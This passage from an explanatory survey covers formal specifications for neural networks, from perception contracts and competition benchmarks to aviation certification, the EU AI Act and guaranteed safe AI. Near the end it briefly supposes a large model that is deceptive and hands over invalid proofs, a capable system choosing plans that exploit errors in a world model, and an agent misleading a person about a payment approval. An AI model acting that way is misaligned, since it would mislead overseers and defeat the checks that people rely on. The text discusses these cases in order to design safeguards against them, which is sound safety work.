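During operation the system has no access to the true state, so it cannot check whether an estimate satisfies the contract. It can instead use the contract to determine which states are compatible with the estimate. In the lane example, an estimate of 2 metres is compatible with every position from −1 to 3.

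Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, learn such sets directly from data. Their quadcopter used the sets to land safely on a pad, while a version without them failed. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, add a rule to control the vehicle as if it were in the riskiest state in the set. They tested this rule on 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios in which vision-network errors had led to safety violations. It made 33 of the scenarios safe and lengthened the journeys by 2.8% on average. They attribute the other 12 failures to sets that did not contain the true state.

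The rule works well for the distance to the car in front, where shorter is always riskier, but a lane has two edges. If the estimated position is 2 metres, the riskiest position is 3, so the controller would move the car by 1.5 metres instead of 1. If the car were really at −1, it would end up at −2.5, and a gust could push it off the road. The uncorrected controller would have kept it within 3 metres.

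Other recent methods also depend on an error bound. *VISION-SLS* (2026) plans a route and its controller together, and its guarantee holds only if the bound on the perception error is valid. In a comparison on a small-scale driving task, which used 64 laser readings instead of pictures, it was safe in 100% of tests, compared with 93% reported for an earlier method. *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) addresses robots that follow a leader by camera. An error bound is useless once the leader leaves the camera's view, so keeping the leader in view is a separate safety requirement.

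### Human performance as the standard

A contract must bound a physical quantity, and a network that only names objects does not provide one. Salay and Czarnecki, who rejected labelled data as a substitute for a specification, worked with Hu, Chechik and colleagues on requirements based on human performance. Under these requirements, the network must still answer correctly when a picture is changed in any way that does not affect people's answers.

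Suppose test subjects read 98% of traffic signs correctly in clear pictures, and this share starts to fall only when fog removes 60% of the contrast. The requirement could then be that the network stays as accurate as it is in clear pictures when fog removes up to 60% of the contrast. This addresses the problem with a fixed distance between pictures, because fog, blur and rain can each have their own limit, determined by experiments with people.

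The requirement concerns accuracy over many pictures, so no single picture can show that a network violates it, and engineers have to test it by sampling. A network that misreads a third of all signs in any weather satisfies it, so engineers also need a requirement for accuracy on clear pictures. The limits are valid only if the experiment resembles the task. Someone who studies a picture for ten seconds may be able to read a sign through fog too thick for a driver with half a second to look. Separate limits for fog and rain also don't cover pictures with both.

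### Concepts from a vision-language model

A vision-language model converts pictures and phrases into lists of numbers in a shared space, where a picture should lie close to phrases that describe it. In 2024, Mangal and colleagues used such a model to supply predicates for specifications. A requirement on an image classifier could be

for all x: f(x) = "truck" ⇒ "metallic" fits x better than "furry"

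This is convenient for a verifier. The usual measure of fit is the cosine of the angle between the picture's vector v and the phrase's vector t. If all phrase vectors have length 1, dividing by the length of v does not affect which phrase fits better, and the comparison becomes

v · (t_metallic − t_furry) > 0

The phrase vectors are fixed, so this is a linear inequality in v, the type of condition verifiers handle best. The network that computes v from the pixels is harder for them to handle because it is large.

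The model learns the predicate's meaning from its training data. If it associates "metallic" with roads, it may count a picture of a dog on a road as metallic. The requirement can expose a classifier that labels furry things as trucks, but a classifier that never outputs "truck" also satisfies it.

### Patterns inside the network

Geng and colleagues (2023) take the specification from the network under test. Each ReLU is either active or inactive for a given picture. If certain ReLUs are active, and others inactive, for nearly all training pictures of a 7, that pattern can serve as the precondition:

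for all x: x produces the pattern for 7 ⇒ f(x) = 7

An activation pattern can cover a much larger region than a ball around one picture. In the earlier two-input network, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the pattern "second ReLU inactive" holds wherever x₁ ≤ x₂, which is half of the input square. A ball of radius 0.1 covers at most 4% of the square. The pattern also helps the verifier, because the output within this region is x₁ + x₂.

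The drawback is that the network determines what counts as a 7. The specification excludes a 7 in unusual handwriting if it doesn't produce the pattern, and requires the label 7 for a 1 that does. A proof shows that one part of the network is consistent with its final answer. It is evidence about real digits only if measurements show that many new 7s and few other digits produce the pattern.

### Consistency from frame to frame

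For video, engineers can require consistency without knowing what is really in front of the camera. Timed quality temporal logic and spatio-temporal perception logic are languages for such requirements. They combine temporal operators with statements about detected objects, including their class, the detector's confidence and the position of their bounding boxes, the rectangles that a detector draws around them. In simplified notation, one requirement is

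G [for every object k: confidence(k) > 0.7 and k is not near the edge ⇒ X (k is still detected, with the same class)]

If a detector reports a pedestrian in frames 1, 2 and 4 but not in frame 3, it violates the formula at frame 2. A program can find such violations in any recording without labels.

A spatial condition can similarly require that a pedestrian's bounding boxes in consecutive frames overlap. At 30 frames per second, a pedestrian walking at 2 metres per second moves about 7 centimetres between frames, so the two boxes should overlap almost completely. If a box 40 pixels wide shifts sideways by 4 pixels, the two boxes share 36/44, or 82%, of the area they cover together. Requiring at least 50% allows for normal movement and detects a box that jumps.

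A correct detector can violate the requirements, for example when a pedestrian walks behind a parked van. Checking also depends on a tracking program to match boxes from one frame to the next, and the tracker can make mistakes. A detector that never reports anything satisfies both requirements, as does one that consistently mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian. Consistency checks are therefore most useful for finding errors in large amounts of unlabelled video.

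### Object detection in the 2026 competition

Ordinary local robustness must be adjusted for detectors, because they output a list of objects instead of a single label. The YOLO benchmark uses a reduced version of a well-known detector, which divides a 52-by-52-pixel picture into a 13-by-13 grid and proposes five bounding boxes per cell, 845 in total. For every small change to the picture, at least one box must still report the original object with a confidence above a threshold.

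Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 instances, and nobody found a counterexample. The property is weaker than it may sound because it requires only "at least one box". A detector can satisfy it and still report objects that aren't there, which could make a car brake unnecessarily. Adversarial training probably also contributed to the high success rate.

The results were very different for a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers whose weights are all plus or minus one. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 instances, and no verifier proved any of them. Both benchmarks use the same method of specification, so success on one perception benchmark is weak evidence of success on another.

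### Boxes around sentences

The safeNLP benchmark applies the same approach to text. It has two small classifiers for sentences that people might send to a chatbot. One detects when users ask whether they are talking to a machine, and the other classifies medical queries. Each network has 128 hidden units and takes 30 numbers as input for each sentence, which come from a language model called Sentence-BERT.

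To specify robustness, the designers took a sentence from the class of interest and produced variants with the same meaning by changing letters and words and by having the language model Vicuna rephrase whole sentences. They converted the variants to numbers and took the smallest box that contains them. The network must give every point in the box the original label. The competition used 1,080 such boxes. The two best verifiers proved that this requirement holds for 418 and found counterexamples for the other 662, or 61%, although the developers had trained the networks on boxes of this kind.

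It is unclear what either result means for real sentences. Suppose each sentence were represented by just two numbers, and two paraphrases of "Are you a robot?" were at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The smallest box around them also contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), but a sentence at either of those points might not mean the same thing. A box in 30 dimensions has 2³⁰ corners, over a billion, which is far more than the number of variants the designers have of each sentence.

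A counterexample may therefore be a list of 30 numbers that no sentence produces, in which case the classifier's mistake can never occur. A box may also contain a sentence with a different meaning, and a proof then guarantees that the classifier will mislabel it. Developers could test for this by converting sentences from the other class to numbers and counting how many fall inside the boxes. Ladner and colleagues do not report such a test. Smaller boxes would contain fewer wrong sentences, but they would also exclude more of the paraphrases that nobody generated.

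The proofs start from the 30 numbers, so they don't cover Sentence-BERT. The designers suggest using verified classifiers to screen messages for a larger system, such as the chatbot, but the proofs wouldn't cover how that system answers the messages it receives.

### Which substitutes can steer retraining

Error contracts translate most directly into a loss. For the car in its lane, the excess over the tolerated error is

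max(0, |e| − (4 − |x|))

An error of 2 metres adds nothing to the training loss when the car is in the centre and 1 when it is at the edge, while the squared error is 4 in both places. Training therefore concentrates on mistakes that could push the car off the road. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) applies a similar idea to a pendulum that a controller must keep within 45 degrees of upright, using a perception network's estimates from camera images. The controller succeeds if the estimates are perfect. Since they never are, the network is designed to make fewer high-risk errors.

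Simulators supply counterexamples along with the correct answers. Girard-Satabin and colleagues suggest adding both to the training data, as in the earlier experiments with generated road scenes.

When a second network supplies the definition, gradients can pass through it to the network under training. The developer has to keep the second network's weights fixed. Otherwise, training could lower the loss by making the generator produce easier images or by changing the definition of "metallic". Even with fixed weights, training may exploit the second network's mistakes.

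| Substitute | What training can use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | failed scenes with their correct answers | the network may learn the simulator's style |
| Generator or vision-language model | gradients through the fixed network | its mistakes become training targets |
| Error contract | a penalty for errors above the tolerance | needs the true state for every picture |
| Human performance | altered pictures with their original labels | covers only the changes tested on people |
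| Frame consistency | a penalty on unlabelled video | rewards a detector that reports nothing |
| Boxes around sentences | the worst point found in each box | some points may have another meaning |
| Activation patterns | little | the patterns change with the weights |

Activation patterns are the least suitable for retraining because every training step alters the network that defines them. A developer could keep the same list of active and inactive ReLUs, but it may select different pictures after retraining. The developer would then have to collect the patterns again and verify a new specification, and that result cannot show whether the network has improved on the old specification.

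## Formal specifications in certification and regulation

A developer who proves a property of a network still has to convince whoever approves the finished product, which for an aircraft is a regulator such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) or the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Both agencies' strict procedures for ordinary software rely on a chain of written requirements that training does not produce.

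### From the aircraft down to the code

Suppose an aircraft must warn its crew before a bearing fails. Engineers break this requirement into smaller ones until each is simple enough to program:

1. The aircraft gives a warning at least ten flying hours before the bearing fails.
2. The monitoring computer estimates the bearing's remaining life to within five hours.
3. One of its programs averages the vibration readings over the last minute.
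4. Certain lines of code add up the readings and divide by their number.

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that developers have to connect what the software does to documented requirements and show by testing that it meets each one. They also have to trace all the code back to requirements, because code without a matching requirement might do something nobody intended.

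A network that estimates the bearing's life breaks the chain after step 2. Recorded data replace step 3, and the weights that training finds replace step 4. No requirement explains why a weight is, say, 0.37 rather than 0.36. In slides for an FAA meeting, the committee developing a planned aviation standard likewise noted that nobody can trace the low-level design directly to functional needs, because a machine developed it (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025).

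Code coverage is also a poor safeguard when engineers test neural networks. They normally measure coverage, the share of the code that their tests execute, because unexecuted code may hide an error. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can give a network 100% coverage, since every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. In the earlier network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the input (0.5, 0.5) runs the whole program and returns 1, which satisfies y ≤ 1.5. The input (1, 1) runs the same code but returns 2, which violates the bound.

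A formal specification can repair part of the chain because a verifier checks the whole network against a requirement, so nobody has to justify individual weights. But somebody still has to write the requirement, and EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, acknowledges that engineers may be unable to fully describe a learned component's behaviour through requirements passed down to it. They certainly cannot do so for a perception component, which has no complete specification.

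### What EASA asks for

EASA's response is "learning assurance", which adds requirements on the data and the training process to the usual ones on the product. The developer has to show, with adequate confidence, that errors in the learning process have been found and corrected, and that the network meets its requirements, generalises to new data and is robust. EASA's Concept Paper Issue 2, published in March 2024, sets these requirements out as numbered objectives. Objective LM-04, for example, calls for numerical bounds on how well the network generalises beyond its training data.

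The guidance permits formal specification but does not require it. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA is exploring formal methods, runtime monitors and automatically generated test data as acceptable ways to meet its objectives. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines yet tell developers which tools or methods to use. A developer can therefore offer a proof or test results. The concept paper is not law, but EASA applies its objectives to individual projects through special conditions.

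Objective LM-03 affects developers who retrain a network on a specification. If they claim that the training process reliably produces a safe network, they should also qualify the training software, that is, show that it can be trusted. EASA prefers evidence about the finished network, with its weights frozen, so property-driven training earns little credit by itself, though it may make the network easier to verify. A proof about the network before it is converted for the aircraft's computer is not enough, because the developer also has to show that the conversion has not degraded it.

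Aviation components have levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. EASA initially accepts learned components only below level B, and only if developers train them offline on labelled examples. These limits still exclude the functions for which a proof would be most valuable.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, which extends it to cover reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate without a person present. The consultation ended on 12 August.

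A separate proposal, NPA 2025-07, would turn guidance into regulation. EASA published it on 10 November 2025 and describes it as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. Here, "specification" means a regulatory text in ordinary language. The comment period closed in March 2026. EASA had not yet published its responses when Ryan (2026) reported on the proposal in September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, so the proposal was not in force at that time.

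EASA's most direct statement on formal methods is a report it wrote with the equipment maker Collins Aerospace in April 2023. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, EASA's summary of the findings, says that formal methods can help assess a network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour for several key certification objectives. The report recommends no particular method or tool and warns that the tools need further development before they can handle large networks.

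Collins had a commercial interest in this conclusion. According to its slides about the project, its goals included influencing what EASA accepts as evidence and positioning the company as a technology leader (Collins Aerospace, 2023). But EASA co-wrote the report, and EASA's follow-up research project, MLEAP, took up the result. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system is one of the three test cases EASA chose for MLEAP.

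### The bearing-life estimator

The report's demonstration is a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings from sensor readings taken over a period of time. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so an error does not immediately endanger a flight. Collins also contributed the estimator to the verification competition, as three convolutional networks of different sizes. Ladner and colleagues describe three types of property:

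| Type | Requirement | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | changing a few inputs barely changes the estimate | 2 to 16 inputs, each changed by 5% to 40% |
| Monotonicity | shifting the readings one way never moves the estimate the wrong way | shifts of 5% to 20% |
| If-then | readings in given ranges lead to an estimate in a given range | several pairs of ranges, some wider than others |

The robustness properties are a case of standard robustness in which only the chosen inputs vary and the rest keep their recorded values. An if-then property needs no recorded input. For example, it might require the estimate to be under 50 hours whenever every vibration reading is between 8 and 10 millimetres per second.

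None of these properties expresses the requirement in step 2 of the chain, "to within five hours". A verifier cannot check that requirement for all inputs because nobody knows the true remaining life for unrecorded readings. *Benchmark* (Kirov and Rollini, 2024) calls stability (its word for robustness) and monotonicity "non-functional" requirements. A network that always outputs "100 hours" satisfies both. Only if-then properties can rule out such a network, and the developer still needs test data to measure accuracy.

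The robustness and monotonicity properties are also local, each tied to one input from a test set. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) replaced each global requirement with a collection of local properties around the test points to make verification efficient. They then combined sound bound calculations with simulations that search for counterexamples. They left calculating how much the replacement loses to future work.

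For a regulator, the weakest part of the argument is that proofs around a thousand test points do not cover an aircraft whose readings fall between them. The proofs are also limited by how many inputs they allow to change. If a network received 400 readings, a property that lets 16 of them change would hold the other 384 fixed, whereas real sensor noise affects all of them. The proofs are still stronger evidence than a thousand individual tests, because each proof covers infinitely many inputs.

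### A joint standard, and the American approach

EASA and the FAA usually recognise each other's approvals on the basis of shared industry standards. For learned components, the shared standard will be ED-324, which SAE International publishes as ARP6983. Its first issue covers networks that are trained on labelled examples, that do not change after deployment, and whose failure would rank no higher than level C. Engineers set requirements for the system and use them to derive requirements for a "machine learning constituent", meaning one or more models and the data processing around them. This makes it possible again to trace requirements from the system down to the level just above the network.

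The standard was still a draft in August 2025, when the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. At that time, SAE International and EUROCAE planned to publish it in June 2026, but a EUROCAE list gave the date as 31 December 2026. The slides describe a "performance-based approach" with thresholds and accepted error rates. They do not present formal specification as compulsory or as a substitute for measured performance.

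The FAA worries that the draft focuses on how developers build a network rather than the network itself. It expects applicants to write requirements for six characteristics: precision, behaviour inside and outside the intended operating conditions, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity, and completeness of the data. A limit on sensitivity is a form of local robustness, which a verifier can check. Expected error is an average, so the developer has to estimate it statistically.

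The FAA has already agreed on a route to approval for one network, which Collins built to recommend cruising altitudes. It ranks at level D because it only advises the pilot. Collins described the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention no formal proof among this evidence. However, the network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so Collins, unlike most developers, had a program that gives the intended answer for new inputs.

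### Road vehicles and the EU AI Act

ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, is the only standard in this section specifically about formal methods. It covers how to use them to assess the robustness of neural networks, but does not set how robust a particular product must be. Developers apply it voluntarily unless a law or contract refers to it.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles and is also voluntary. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI component and collect evidence that the component meets them. They may use formal methods but are not required to.

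Article 15 of the EU AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their life. It does not mention formal specification. The Act also does not specify which inputs may change, by how much, or how far the output may move, so someone has to choose these before a verifier can check robustness.

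Harmonised standards are supposed to fill the gap. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the part of the law the standard covers. The European Commission asked the European standards bodies for "detailed technical specifications" of the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. These need not be formal, because a standard could prescribe a test procedure instead. One of the drafts, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282), covers cybersecurity. It reached the public enquiry stage in May 2026 and did not yet count as harmonised.

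The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its obligations start in phases. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its first-reading text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the Commission had proposed partly to give companies more time to meet the high-risk requirements. These requirements apply to aircraft indirectly, through EASA's own rules. NPA 2025-07 responds to the chapter of the Act that contains Article 15.

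| Document | Formal specification | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | permitted | guidance, not law |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | open until EASA adopts a final text | proposal |
| EASA and Collins report | demonstrated, no method recommended | research report |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | not compulsory in the 2025 summary | publication planned for 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | explains how to use it for robustness | published, voluntary |
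| ISO/PAS 8800 | permitted | published, voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | not mentioned | law, with phased obligations |
| Harmonised standards for Article 15 | not yet settled | in preparation |

A developer seeking approval can therefore use formal specification, but none of these documents requires it. Keeping it optional is reasonable while verifiers can handle only some networks and some requirements. A rule requiring proofs today would either exclude most perception components or encourage developers to prove whatever is easiest.

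### Could general-purpose AI have a specification?

The regulators' documents mostly concern components that do one job. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a much more ambitious use of specifications called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof others can check. The question is still whether a system S in an environment E satisfies a property Φ, but E now includes as much of the world as the system can affect.

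Formal verification may not scale to today's language models, which have dozens of layers and many billions of weights. The largest network that Ladner and colleagues describe in the 2026 competition's image benchmarks has 138 million weights, and its properties concern changes to pixels. The competition also includes two transformers, the type of network behind language models, but the designers made them shallow and narrow so that verifiers could handle them. They have two and three layers, and classify only about 60% of ordinary pictures correctly.

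The strongest version of the proposal avoids this problem because nobody has to verify the large model. Engineers could ask it to design something smaller, such as a power grid controller, and to prove that the design keeps every line within its limits. A simple program would then check the proof. If that checker is correct, it would reject an invalid proof even if the large model were mistaken or deceptive. Proofs are also becoming quick to write. In the drone study, an AI tool wrote them in minutes.

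Making proofs easier to produce does not help with the other two parts, which are where critics focus. One objection is that harm cannot be defined by the system's output alone. Suppose someone asks a chatbot what happens when bleach and ammonia mix. A cleaner needs the answer to avoid making a toxic gas, and a poisoner could use it to make one. The question and answer are the same in both cases, so no formula over text can permit one and forbid the other. To tell the cases apart, a world model would have to predict what the reader does next.

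The other objection is that a proof is only as reliable as the world model it uses. Suppose a proof limits the probability of a disaster to one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important. The overall limit on the probability of a disaster is then about 1%, and a better proof cannot lower it. A capable system increases the risk from model errors because it searches for the plan that scores best in the model. If ten of 10,000 plans score very well only because of an error in the model, the search will tend to pick one of those ten.

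Defenders can reply that a world model need not be exact. The proof for the car in the crosswind covers every gust within a bound, whatever its cause, and a monitor can switch to a simple backup when measurements leave the assumed range. Engineers can also restrict the system to a domain where they already have good models, and require only that it avoid certain physical states. These are good answers for a power grid or a chemical plant, but they do not work for a system that talks to millions of people, because nobody has a bound on what people will do with its advice.

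The proposal is therefore much more convincing as a way to use general-purpose AI to build specialised systems with guarantees than as a way to guarantee the behaviour of a general-purpose assistant.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds research in this direction through its Safeguarded AI programme, whose grants in 2026 supported basic work on specification languages. Capucci and colleagues acknowledge ARIA funding for three of the researchers who developed Quantitative Linear Logic, the differentiable logic described earlier. The logic is useful groundwork for the specification part of the proposal, but it does not address how to model the world or define harm.

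### Specifications in prose

Companies that sell general-purpose models describe the behaviour they want in ordinary language, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. They can write one sentence instructing a model to avoid causing serious harm, and a reader will understand roughly what it means for the question about bleach. Unlike any formula in the verification competition, that sentence also applies to situations its writers never imagined.

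Nobody can prove that a model complies with the document, because people may disagree about whether a given answer follows it, which leaves no exact counterexample to search for. Developers can test the model on many conversations and have people or other models grade the answers, but the resulting score applies only to those conversations and depends on the graders' judgement.

Some rules for AI agents, models that take actions through software, can have exact definitions. A company might require

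G [the agent makes payment n ⇒ a person has already approved payment n]

This is a safety property of the agent's log and does not refer to the weights or the meaning of any text. An ordinary program between the agent and the bank can enforce it by blocking any payment that lacks an approval, however the agent behaves. The formula cannot express whether the person understood what they were approving, or whether the agent misled them about it.
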